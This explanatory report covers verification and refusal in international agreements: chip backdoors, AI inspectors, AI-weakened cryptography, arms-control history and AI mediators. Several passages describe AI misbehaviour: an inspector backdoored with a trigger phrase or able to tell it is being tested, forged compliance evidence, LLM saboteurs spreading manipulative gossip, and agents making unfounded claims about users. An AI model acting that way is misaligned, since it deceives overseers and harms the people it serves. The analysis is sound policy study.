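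China has already voiced suspicion that American chips contain back doors, which are hidden ways to get into a system or control it. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that building them in would help hackers.

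The regulator published no evidence of a back door, and China had a commercial reason to make its companies wary of American chips. But even if Nvidia's denial was true, Nvidia would have struggled to prove it. It is hard to show that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no hidden function, and customers can't inspect the inner workings of the company that designed it.

The lawmakers' main proposal was the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 to make exporters build location checks into advanced chips. It was still a bill when China summoned Nvidia, so the prospect of tracking was enough to cause suspicion.

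A server can check a chip's location by sending it a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key, and timing the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. This reveals very little about what the chip is doing, but it is hard for the Chinese buyer to know that the chip has no hidden functions. The Trilateral experts dealt with the same worry by planning to design and build their machine together, whereas the American bill would impose a device on the buyer.

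Sealed computing environments use features of a processor to keep programs and data hidden from the machine's owner, and can produce a signed record of which program ran. In principle, a company could have its secret AI model checked inside one without showing the model to the inspector. But both sides would still have to trust whoever made the processor and its signing keys.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests running checks on secret data in a purpose-built data centre that both sides have verified, and adding simple verification hardware to ordinary data centres. A device with one job should be easier to inspect than an AI chip, which is also why the Trilateral machine had no hard drive. Harack and colleagues think a few years of serious effort could make it possible to verify rules on AI in data centres. Baker and colleagues are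 also hopeful, but say that many of the technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested, and that determined states could probably get around the technical checks until research has made substantial progress.

The nuclear experience is a reason to expect delays. The Trilateral machine had to check three things about plutonium, and the IAEA still had not authenticated the machine 14 years after the project began. But governments had lost interest for most of that time, so a well-funded programme with a likely treaty might go faster.

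### An AI system as the inspector

An AI inspector could read one party's confidential data and report only whether that party complies. It could judge things that a plutonium detector can't, such as whether a million lines of training code match what a company has declared. The inspected party would again have reason to fear that the inspector might leak its secrets, and the other side that it might have been rigged to report compliance.

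The company would worry that the AI inspector might leak what it read. One precaution is to let the inspector give a single yes-or-no answer and then erase its memory. But if the answer is no, the company will want to know why, and even a short written explanation could contain a secret. Without an explanation, nobody can easily tell a violation from a mistake. The American engineers had much the same problem with their prototypes.

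The rival would worry that someone had trained the AI inspector to approve any file containing a certain phrase, or that the company had planted text in its files to mislead it. The remedy that MacArthur and colleagues propose for machines would work less well here. Every copy of an AI model is identical, so a hidden flaw would be in all of them. Taking one apart would show billions of numbers whose purpose researchers only partly understand. Testing it on sample files would help, but a capable model might be able to tell from the files whether it was being tested. The Trilateral design hid this information from the measuring equipment, but it is unclear how to hide it from an AI that has to read the evidence.

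The rival could supply its own AI inspector, which would run in a sealed environment on the company's premises. The rival would then have less reason to fear that the company had rigged the inspector. The company could accept this if the only output was one word, "yes" or "no", but it would risk the inspector reporting a violation that never happened. A "no" should therefore probably start a human investigation rather than trigger a penalty.

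### If AI can weaken the cryptography

Signed location reports and sealed computing environments rely on mathematical problems that nobody is supposed to be able to solve quickly. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that the two AI developers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and said the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

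A cryptographic weakness could harm verification in two ways. If someone can forge signatures, a smuggled chip can appear to be in a permitted country, or a data centre can produce false records of its work. Inspectors can limit the damage by switching to a better signature scheme, although they may no longer trust the older records. If someone can break the encryption, switching does not protect data that a rival has already copied. A state that hands over encrypted secrets must therefore trust the encryption for as long as the secrets matter, which for a warhead design could be decades.

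Some designers have planned for rivals who don't trust each other's algorithms. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* proposes that countries track warheads by exchanging commitments, which are scrambled records that a country can later reveal but cannot alter. The system relies partly on hash functions, which turn a record into a short fingerprint. Its prototype combines hash functions, including a version of the Russian GOST function, so that neither country has to rely entirely on the other's.

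The simplest way to combine two hash functions is to put their fingerprints side by side. A cheat who wanted to swap one record for another would need a false record that matched both fingerprints, so the commitment holds as long as either function is sound. But the record stays secret only if neither fingerprint reveals it. Combining the functions this way therefore protects the inspector from forgery but may leave the owner more exposed to leaks.

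Secrecy about which algorithms are weak would also create a political problem. If the US government alone knew which ones were weak and offered China a verification device, China would have to wonder whether the Americans had chosen the algorithm because it was strong or because they could break it. The companies' assurance about the American post-quantum standards might not convince China, which already suspects American chips. China could insist on adding its own algorithm, but the United States would then have the same doubts about it.

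AI developers would also be inspected. A company whose unreleased model can forge a signature might be able to fake the evidence that it is obeying the rules, and if it meant to cheat, it would keep that ability secret.

Methods that don't depend on hard mathematics avoid this risk. The Trilateral machine kept its secrets behind metal shielding and erased them when the power went off. An inspector with unlimited computing power still couldn't recover a warhead's design from a bubble-detector count of 1,000, because the count contains no information about the design. AI verification has nothing quite so neat. Power meters and guarded buildings don't rely on cryptography, but a power meter can show that a data centre is busy without showing what it is computing.

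## How crises and changes of leadership turned refusal into acceptance, and back

Governments sometimes accept a tool they refused a few years earlier, or abandon one they have used for a decade. These reversals help separate the causes of refusal, because most other things about the rivals stayed the same.

### Why doubt about a rival can help

Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that uncertainty about a rival can lead to arms control, whereas most research, including Fearon's work on private information, treats it as a cause of conflict. When a country gets a new leader or faces mass protests, other governments become less sure that its old policy will continue. That doubt can be enough, even if they don't think the new leader is better than the last one.

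Suppose A gains 10 if both sides limit a weapon, but loses 20 if B cheats. Light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports, lowers A's payoff by 1 whether or not B cheats, and halves the loss from cheating. Intrusive inspection lowers A's payoff by 4, partly because it exposes secrets, and prevents the loss from cheating, though A still gains nothing from the deal if B cheats.

| Chance that B would cheat | Informal restraint | Lightly monitored treaty | Intrusively verified treaty | A's best choice |
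|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 8.5 | 8 | 5.5 | Informal restraint |
| 20 per cent | 4 | 5 | 4 | Light treaty |
| 50 per cent | −5 | −1 | 1 | Intrusive treaty |
| 90 per cent | −17 | −9 | −3 | No deal |

If A used to trust B, and unrest in B raises the chance of cheating from 5 to 20 per cent, A will want a formal treaty where an understanding used to be enough. Vaynman calls this hedging. If A distrusted B, and a new leader in B lowers the chance from 90 to 50 per cent, a treaty with inspectors becomes worth the risk, even though A still thinks B is as likely to cheat as not. If the chance fell only to 70 per cent, A would lose 1 from that treaty and should stay out.

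Vaynman collected about 225 arms control agreements made since 1713, making them only slightly more common than wars between states. Vaynman counts changes of leader and cabinet as volatility, along with riots, strikes and demonstrations. Vaynman's dissertation, also called *Enemies in Agreement* (2014), uses statistical tests that cover 1816 to 2007 and control for other influences on arms control. Both leadership changes and public unrest made an agreement more likely, and the kind of monitoring states chose depended on their past relations.

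India and Pakistan are one of Vaynman's examples of hedging. In February 1999, during a mild thaw and after both countries had changed governments, they signed the Lahore Declaration and agreed to warn each other of missile tests. But both had also tested nuclear weapons the year before, which was reason enough to want a warning. Egypt and Israel chose the riskier option in their 1979 peace treaty, which limited forces in the Sinai and put outside observers there. The treaty followed food riots in Egypt and the election of a new Israeli government, but the United States was also offering both countries a great deal of aid.

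Vaynman's main case is the INF Treaty of 1987. American officials were unsure about Gorbachev, and Soviet advisers were studying how much the Iran–Contra scandal had weakened Reagan. But a new leader may also want different things. Egel and Vaynman (2021) discuss the change in Soviet attitudes to secrecy in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*. That change would have made inspections easier to agree on even if American opinion of Gorbachev had stayed the same.

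Other causes could produce the same correlation. An economic slump might both cause protests and make a government want to spend less on weapons. The hedging cases count somewhat against this explanation, because friendly states already saving money through an informal understanding would not need a treaty to keep doing so.

Volatility is also a poor predictor of when rivals will reach a deal. Leaders change often, but 225 agreements in three centuries is an average of less than one a year worldwide. If a pair of rivals reached an agreement in 1 per cent of quiet years and 2 per cent of turbulent ones, turbulence would double the chance of a deal, but 98 out of 100 turbulent years would still pass without one.

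Turmoil can also make signing agreements harder. Countries with more domestic uncertainty are less likely to sign preferential trade agreements, perhaps because their negotiators can't tell what support they will have next year. *Re-election and Renegotiation* models talks with a government that may lose an election. Any agreement that government signs becomes the starting point for its successor's demands. In the model, the threat of defeat can help the talks or make them fail. Vaynman's argument concerns doubt about the other side, but a change of leader often creates doubt on both sides.

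### The hotline after Cuba

In March 1960 Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, published an open letter urging Eisenhower and Khrushchev to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. Gerard Smith, who later negotiated SALT I, proposed the same thing from inside the State Department. Other American diplomats, the American military and the Kremlin all objected, and no line was set up at the time.

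During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington took almost twelve hours to receive and decode a long message in which Khrushchev suggested a way to end the standoff. Before Kennedy had answered it, Moscow radio broadcast a second message with tougher terms. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled giving his urgent cables to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle.

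In December 1962 the United States formally proposed a direct communications link with the Soviet Union, in a package that also included exchanges of military missions. The Soviet Union accepted only the link, in April 1963. The two governments signed the agreement in June, and the line, a teleprinter rather than a telephone, opened on 30 August. The Cuban missile crisis was probably what changed their minds, since Kennedy and Khrushchev had both been in office before it, no legislature had to vote, and teleprinters were old technology.

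The hotline was easier to accept because it cost very little and revealed almost nothing. Each country encrypted its messages with tapes of random characters, which it delivered through its own embassy, so neither had to show the other its secret ciphers. During the same months, Khrushchev refused to allow more than three inspections a year for a test ban. The Cuban missile crisis persuaded both leaders to accept a hotline but did not persuade Khrushchev to allow more inspections, because a crisis can convince leaders that they need a tool without reducing how much inspectors would learn.

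During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American planes were flying to help a damaged American ship, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake the flights for an attack.

### Calls that China did not take

The United States and China agreed to set up a hotline between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. In May 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Jiang Zemin would not speak to President Clinton for about a week. In April 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, the American ambassador could not reach a senior Chinese official by phone for about twelve hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

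China may ignore calls in order to show resolve, as Weisiger suggests. Or Chinese officials may have no authority to say anything until the top leadership has met, in which case a faster line would not speed up the answer.

China may also fear that a reliable hotline would make the United States bolder. Suppose American and Chinese forces have 100 close encounters a year, each with a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a serious clash. If a hotline halves that chance, but the Americans feel safer and double the number of encounters, China faces the same risk as before and has twice as many American ships and planes near its coast.

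American and Soviet leaders set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both. Washington and Beijing agreed on theirs when relations were fairly good, and Chinese leaders had not been through a comparable crisis with the United States. That may explain why Chinese leaders value the hotlines less. But the incidents between China and the United States were also less dangerous. A misunderstanding over Cuba could have killed millions of people, while keeping an ambassador waiting after a mid-air collision did China very little harm.

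### The warning centre and the biological weapons protocol

In January 1995 Russian radar operators briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and aides activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share missile launch data. They had reason to think it would work, because American and Russian officers had sat together at a base in Colorado at the turn of the millennium in case the Y2K computer bug set off false warnings.

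The Moscow centre never opened. The two governments could not agree on whether the United States should pay Russian taxes on the equipment or who would be liable if something went wrong. Their quarrel over American missile defences later made agreement harder. Secrecy was probably not the main obstacle, because the officers in Colorado had already shared warning data. The tax dispute looks trivial beside the risk of a nuclear war started by mistake, and a determined president could surely have settled it. It seems likely that nobody senior enough cared to overrule the lawyers, since the rocket scare was more than five years old when the presidents signed and Clinton left office seven months later.

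The United States also rejected a plan to verify the ban on biological weapons soon after a new president took office. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining it. From 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol under which countries would declare certain laboratories and factories and accept visits and investigations. In July 2001, six months after George W. Bush became president, American diplomats rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats but would put military and commercial secrets at risk.

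Many American officials disliked the protocol before Bush became president. Drug companies and parts of the government had resisted intrusive visits throughout the 1990s, and Clinton had supported the talks without settling the argument. Bush's arrival determined when the United States rejected the protocol, and perhaps how bluntly.

Their objection fits Coe and Vaynman's transparency-security trade-off well. A vaccine factory uses much of the same equipment as a weapons plant, and its staff could destroy the evidence quickly. A visit might add little to the chance of catching a cheat while showing outsiders how a company makes its products. Supporters of the protocol replied that declarations and visits would at least make cheating more awkward. But if the American estimate was right, the United States was sensible to refuse.

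That autumn somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI later concluded that the sender worked at a US Army laboratory. The attack did not make the government want the protocol, because visits to declared factories would do little to stop one person from posting anthrax. In December the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate.

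### What a Senate vote costs

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the American Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators can block one. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty got 48 votes in October 1999, 19 short.

The treaty's monitoring network operates even though the treaty is not in force. Its roughly 300 stations and laboratories monitor shock waves and airborne radioactive particles, and they detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. Congress pays the American share through the ordinary budget, which doesn't need a two-thirds vote. The stations also reveal little about the countries that host them. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was only copying the American position, but promised to keep its stations running. On-site inspections can't begin until all 44 countries whose ratification the treaty requires have ratified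 it.

Presidents can try to win the votes they need for a treaty by making concessions. *Ratification Premium* finds that Republican presidents had no trouble getting arms treaties ratified, while Democratic presidents had to make large concessions to win key endorsements. Carter came close to getting SALT II ratified in exchange for higher defence spending. Then a series of crises, the worst of which was the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, changed how Americans saw the Soviet Union, and the concessions he needed to make became too large. The Cuban crisis had made leaders worry about accidental war, which a hotline could help prevent. After Afghanistan, senators worried about Soviet intentions, so every promise in the treaty looked less reliable.

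In the United States, winning support for arms control usually means funding other weapons, as Perkovich explains in *No Losers*. Senator Stuart Symington complained in 1972 that the Nixon administration was using the SALT talks to "sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures". Obama won ratification of New START, a nuclear treaty with Russia, by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, after agreeing to a major modernisation of America's nuclear weapons.

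### How New START ended

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At these bases, the hosts stated how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The hosts then opened its nose, and the inspectors counted the warheads, which were covered to hide their exact shape. If Russia had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, ten random checks would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of those missiles.

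Both countries stopped the inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the treaty was due to end eleven months later. The first Trump administration had considered letting it expire, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2024), but the Biden administration agreed within two weeks of taking office to a Russian proposal to extend it. Russia's proposal was already waiting, so the change of president clearly made the difference. Uncertainty had little to do with it, because everyone knew Biden wanted the treaty.

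The New START inspections never restarted. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let American inspectors return, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said that Ukraine had attacked Russian bomber bases with Western help, and that the Americans now wanted to inspect such bases.

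This fear was plausible, much like Saddam Hussein's. But Russia also stopped sending the United States data about its nuclear forces, which didn't require letting inspectors near its bases, while promising to keep to the limits on numbers. Some of that data showed where particular bombers were, so security may have been part of the reason. Russia still seems to have been partly trying to punish the United States for helping Ukraine. The war had given Russia more to gain from refusing, and perhaps also more to lose from being inspected.

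In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to the treaty's main limits for one more year, according to the Quincy Institute, an American think tank. Trump, who was president again, told *The New York Times* in January, "If it expires, it expires". Two days before the deadline, the Russian analyst Fyodor Lukyanov said on the podcast *The Trialogue* that Trump had welcomed the proposal in public but that Moscow had seen no further move from Washington. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026. IGCC's *What Does the Future of Arms Control Hold?* (2026) notes that it was the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. At the end of March the United States had still not responded to Putin's proposal and the two countries had no new agreement, according to Zubenko's interview *A New Strategic Reality* (2026).

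The day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, an American under-secretary of state, said that any future agreement would have to account for all of Russia's nuclear weapons, including the shorter-range ones the treaty left out, and for China's growing arsenal. CGSR's *Annotated Bibliography* (2026), from a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, summarises his statement.

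Such a deal would be hard to write. Perkovich explains that the United States thinks it must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time. He doubts that either country would accept the larger American force this would require. If the United States insists on as many warheads as Russia and China have together, and Russia insists on as many as the United States, China can have none. He also thinks that recent American administrations have invited China to talks on terms they knew it would reject, because the invitation helped them get money for new weapons.

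No inspections have replaced those under New START, and satellites can't show how many warheads are on each missile. A 1988 agreement that doesn't depend on New START requires the United States and Russia to notify each other before they launch long-range missiles.

Trump's return made American foreign policy much less predictable, which, if Vaynman is right, should have improved the chances of a closely verified treaty. One case can't disprove a claim about averages, and an agreement could still come. But New START was extended just after Biden replaced Trump and expired a year after Trump returned, so a change of leader on its own predicts little. Biden wanted to keep the existing treaty, while Trump wanted a different one that would also bind China, which had never agreed to limit its arsenal.

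## AI as mediator, negotiator and arbitrator

Washington and Moscow accepted the hotline in 1963 partly because it was inexpensive and revealed almost nothing. Designers of AI tools for settling disputes hope to offer the same advantages. An AI system can work cheaply, keep each side's secrets from the other, and consider far more possible deals than a human mediator. That would help rivals who refuse because of the expense, because they fear exposing secrets, or because nobody has thought of a deal both would accept. But many of the refusals described so far had other causes.

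### Delegates, a neutral mediator and a cheap arbitrator

In 2026 Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might handle advanced AI, published designs for several such tools in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. In the negotiation design, each party has an AI delegate that reads the background documents, asks its party about anything unclear, and plans how to bargain. The delegates communicate through an AI mediator run by a trusted third party. The mediator can hear each side's secrets without passing them on, and it looks for deals that everyone would like. Each delegate then takes the proposal back to its party and explains what it would take to get better terms.

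For arbitration, the parties would put a clause in their contract that sends any dispute to an AI arbitrator. The system first checks its understanding of the contract with them. If a dispute arises, it collects the records, interviews both sides, considers the case from several points of view, and gives a ruling with reasons. It can also release money that the parties deposited beforehand. The loser can pay a small fee for a more thorough review, or a larger one to involve human reviewers.

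Forethought expects businesses to adopt AI negotiation tools sooner than diplomats, because faster negotiation saves businesses money. It thinks the security that high-stakes talks require isn't possible yet, and that nobody knows how to make sure an AI delegate serves the real interests of whoever it represents instead of just pleasing them. It also expects people to want strong evidence that an AI arbitrator is impartial before they agree to be bound by its decisions on anything important. Its suggestions for a first trial include setting the temperature of an office.

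In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit body that administers arbitrations, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. The system drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews it. Construction is a favourable place to start because builders and their clients often have a contract that commits them to arbitration anyway. For the same reason, uptake there will show whether people prefer a cheaper arbitrator, but not whether an AI arbitrator can attract people who would otherwise refuse to arbitrate.

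The best-known trial of AI mediation with people tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine (2024). Small groups in Britain wrote down their views on political questions. The system drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support, then revised it after the members criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that AI can find wording people accept. It is very weak evidence about rivals who would lose something by agreeing, because the participants had chosen to take part in a study and endorsing a statement committed them to nothing.

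### When AI agents can choose a mediator

Researchers have also offered coordination tools to AI agents and recorded whether they used them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four games in which players do worse if they all act selfishly than if they all cooperate. In the simplest, the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The researchers told the models to maximise their own points, and the newer models nearly always defected.

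In one version of the experiment, players could let a mediator choose their move by a published rule. The players proposed the rules and voted on them. A good rule for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. Under this rule, a player's score is as follows:

| Player's choice | Other player delegates | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
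|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the other player does, so a player has no reason to refuse. In another version, players could sign contracts to pay each other based on what each did. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 0.07 without any tool, 0.70 with a mediator and 0.80 with contracts. In a simulation where users switched to the models that scored best, scores with either tool rose to almost 1. The oldest model, GPT-4o, scored only 0.24 with a mediator. It sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but then picked a move at random to stay unpredictable.

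These results suggest that capable AI agents usually recognise a tool that is plainly good for them. But the games left out most of the reasons for refusing discussed so far. Everyone knew the payoffs, all the players gained equally from cooperating, and the mediator always followed its rule. The mediator also had more power than an ordinary one, because a player who had delegated to it couldn't reject the result. In that respect it was more like an arbitrator whose ruling everyone knew in advance.

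In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) ran a simulated market for 200 rounds in which the agents had more ways to say no. Eighteen copies of the language model DeepSeek-V3 each produced one good and needed two others. Any agent could cheat by taking a partner's goods and delivering nothing, and the researchers gradually added saboteurs that always cheated. A free mediator would ensure that both sides delivered if both asked it to. The agents used it for 57.8 per cent of trades. None of the remaining trades ended in cheating, so the agents may have skipped the mediator mainly when they didn't need it.

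Binding contracts did much worse. Agents proposed 4,817, of which 30 per cent were rejected or expired unanswered. In 21 per cent of the contracts that fell due, one side broke the agreement and had to pay a penalty worth twice as much as a traded unit. The market completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when agents could only talk, and honest agents ended up slightly poorer than with no tool at all. Ng and Shen think the agents saw the penalty as a risk and that the extra steps gave them more chances to refuse. Honest agents also gained little from being bound to promises they would have kept anyway.

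Honest agents earned 29 per cent more with the mediator than without any tool, but each version was run only once. The researchers also tried language models as saboteurs. The most effective ones cut honest agents' earnings by 13 per cent, while the first, clumsy ones raised them by 14 per cent. Ng and Shen suggest that the clumsy ones gave everyone more partners to trade with. Results might also vary this much between runs, in which case the damage from the most effective saboteurs could be partly chance.

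Those saboteurs told an agent about a real trade its partner had made and added a claim nobody could check, such as that the partner was saving its best offers for someone else. In one stretch of 50 rounds, honest agents traded with each other 28.5 per cent less than they had when the saboteurs were simpler. A mediator that guarantees delivery can't help if gossip has put two agents off trading with each other.

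### One agent for everyone, or one each?

Forethought's design gives every party its own delegate. A single AI system serving them all would be simpler. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in 77 scenarios where users had to share a computing budget, a queue for adding code to a project, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. Either one agent saw everybody's requests, or each user had an agent and the agents could message each other. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got these results.

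| Shared resource | Measure | One shared agent | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Code queue | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

In the group orders and bookings, the shared agent met one user's special request about twice as often as separate agents did. Separate agents often confirmed an order before a message about the request reached them. In 65 to 77 per cent of these episodes, depending on the model, an agent made a change that went against another user's request. In more than half of the episodes with Claude models, an agent made an unfounded claim about someone, according to Opus 5 itself, which the researchers used as the judge. Agents also did less in large groups. When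 the number of users sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent.

Better procedures fixed many of these failures. When the system stopped an agent from confirming an order until it had read its messages, 73 per cent of the failed Opus 5 episodes succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers reran them without the change. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents across all scenarios from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the shared agent's 84.3 per cent. Much of the trouble therefore seems to have come from poor organisation rather than from the users' conflicting interests.

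These scores mostly measure what is best for the group, which may not be best for each user. Suppose separate agents get two researchers 15 each from a shared budget, while a shared agent gets 60 for the one with the more urgent project and 4 for the other. The total more than doubles, but the second researcher is right to insist on a separate agent. The users in the computing scenarios also honestly reported how important their work was. Real users would have a reason to exaggerate if they knew that a shared agent would rank their projects by importance.

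### What cheaper and more private talks would change

AI could remove cost as a reason for refusing many small mediations, but people who opted out of English small-claims mediation sessions mostly did so for other reasons. Attending a session takes £54 worth of a manager's time, which a business recovers if the session makes it about 4.4 percentage points more likely to avoid a hearing. If an AI delegate cut that cost to £5, an increase of 0.4 points would be enough.

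AI could also find deals that people miss. If a trade dispute covers ten issues with three possible outcomes each, there are 59,049 possible packages, and a human mediator can try only a few of them. Two AI delegates, one for each side, could score every package in private, and the mediator could reveal one that both sides prefer to no deal. Neither side would have to risk looking weak by making the first offer, or could think less of a proposal because the other side had suggested it. This would help more in a dispute over many issues, where each side can give way on those it cares less about, than in a dispute over a single border.

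The delegates would still have reason to lie. If A's delegate scores a barely acceptable package as unacceptable, the mediator may find one that suits A better, or may find no package. Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result applies to AI mediators as much as to human ones. Forethought accepts this, and hopes to design a mediator so that lying rarely helps or delegates can't easily tell when it would.

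Overconfidence looks easier to reduce. Unlike the English telephone mediators, an AI mediator could read all the documents and give both sides the same estimate of who would win. In the earlier example of a £2,000 claim, the two sides were £800 apart because each thought it had an 80 per cent chance of winning. If the estimate lowered each side's confidence to 55 per cent, the claimant would accept £900 and the defendant would pay up to £1,100.

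A good forecast can also cause refusals. Forethought suggests public databases of past rulings, so that people can see before they commit how an AI arbitrator would probably decide. A party that learns it would probably lose then has a good reason not to sign, just as governments keep the cases they most expect to lose out of the International Court of Justice. A forecast therefore helps people who have to face a ruling anyway, but it may lead people who can refuse arbitration to do so.

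An AI arbitrator can enforce its ruling if the parties have already deposited what they are arguing about. A construction firm can deposit £100,000, but a state can't deposit a stretch of coast or a promise not to build missiles. If one rival expects to be much stronger next year, the other has as much reason to fear a broken promise after AI mediation as after any other kind. A state that agreed to send all its future disputes to an AI arbitrator would also give up control over which disputes go to arbitration, which the US Senate refused to do in 1912.

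### Negotiators in a sealed environment

An inventor looking for money has to explain the invention to an investor, who may then use it without paying. To prevent this, *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both sides send AI delegates into a sealed computing environment, where the inventor's delegate shows the investor's delegate everything. If the delegates agree on a price, the system releases the invention to the investor and the money to the inventor. If either delegate rejects the deal, the system deletes the whole conversation.

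Suppose the invention is worth £10 million with the investor's help and £4 million without it. If the inventor is afraid to explain it, there is no deal and the inventor gets £4 million. In the sealed environment, the delegates split the extra £6 million equally, so the investor pays £7 million and each side gains £3 million. The investor can cap its delegate's spending, and the inventor's delegate can reject offers that are too low, so the arrangement can still work if the delegates occasionally make mistakes.

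Sealed environments can be broken into, so the inventor might divide the secret among several suppliers of secure hardware in such a way that *k* of them would have to conspire to steal it. If each has a chance *p* of being caught, and all of them pay a penalty *C* when any one is, the scheme can protect a secret worth up to

*kC* × [1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>] / (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If the penalty is £1 million and the chance of getting caught is 50 per cent, one supplier can protect a secret worth £1 million, and three can protect one worth £21 million. Inventors with more valuable secrets should reveal only part of them. A military secret could be worth far more than any penalty a supplier could pay. A government that ordered its own chip companies to break in could also protect them from punishment.

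A sealed environment would suit rivals best when they have something a delegate can inspect. Suppose B has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning from 40 to 70 per cent, but only while A doesn't know about it. B now expects 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting, so it will concede at most 40. A still thinks a fight is worth 50 and demands at least that much, so they fight. If B's delegate could show the weapon's design to A's delegate in a sealed environment, the two might agree on 30 for A, which is more than the 20 A would really get from a fight.

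But A's government would then receive an unexplained deal worth 30 when it had expected 50 from fighting. If it trusted its delegate, it would realise from the terms that B was hiding something important, even though the conversation had been deleted, and could start looking for it. If it didn't trust its delegate, it would turn the deal down. A sealed environment also doesn't help if the secret is how much suffering B's leaders would tolerate, because they have no design to show and as much reason to bluff inside it as outside.

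AI delegates also don't reliably disclose more when they have evidence that they are in a sealed environment. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models play the inventor's delegate in 2,000 short exchanges. One of the ten, Claude Opus 4.6, also scored how much each reply disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the delegate knew | Average disclosure |
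|---|---|
| The environment was not sealed | 0.30 |
| Someone said it was sealed | 0.45 |
| Someone said it was sealed, and a hardware check passed | 0.47 |
| Someone said it was sealed, but the hardware check failed | 0.09 |

The passing check made little difference on average because it raised some models' scores and lowered others'. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. In an earlier trial using the board game Diplomacy, AI players that could hold sealed talks made fewer and weaker alliances than those that couldn't.

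Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models detect signs of danger well but can't reliably tell when they are safe. Yet the cautious models were in a way right, because the researchers had made up the hardware check and nothing was sealed. Such a check reaches a language model only as text that somebody has supplied. An inventor would probably do better to check the environment first and then decide what the delegate may reveal.

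### Making failure less costly

Even delegates who know everything about each other can disagree over who should gain more. In the opening example, any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both A and B better off than a fight. A's delegate might propose 60, which splits the gains equally, while B's proposes 51, which is close to an equal share of the prize. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that greater intelligence wouldn't settle this. The delegates could try to agree on a rule of fairness first, but every rule favours one of them, so they would have the same quarrel about the rule.

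Torges thinks two reasonable systems might still negotiate a rule that both can accept, but he wouldn't count on it, especially if their developers trained them separately. He suggests that the developers reach an arrangement early, before they can tell whom it would favour. They could train systems that bargain in compatible ways, or build one system together. A joint system would avoid bargaining between AIs, but the developers would first have to agree on whose aims it should serve.

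A safe Pareto improvement is a commitment that leaves every party at least as well off as before, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone, so it avoids the question of who should win. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates the idea with Chicken, a game in which two players each choose to dare or swerve.

| What the players choose | Original scores | Scores under the commitment |
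|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares and the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

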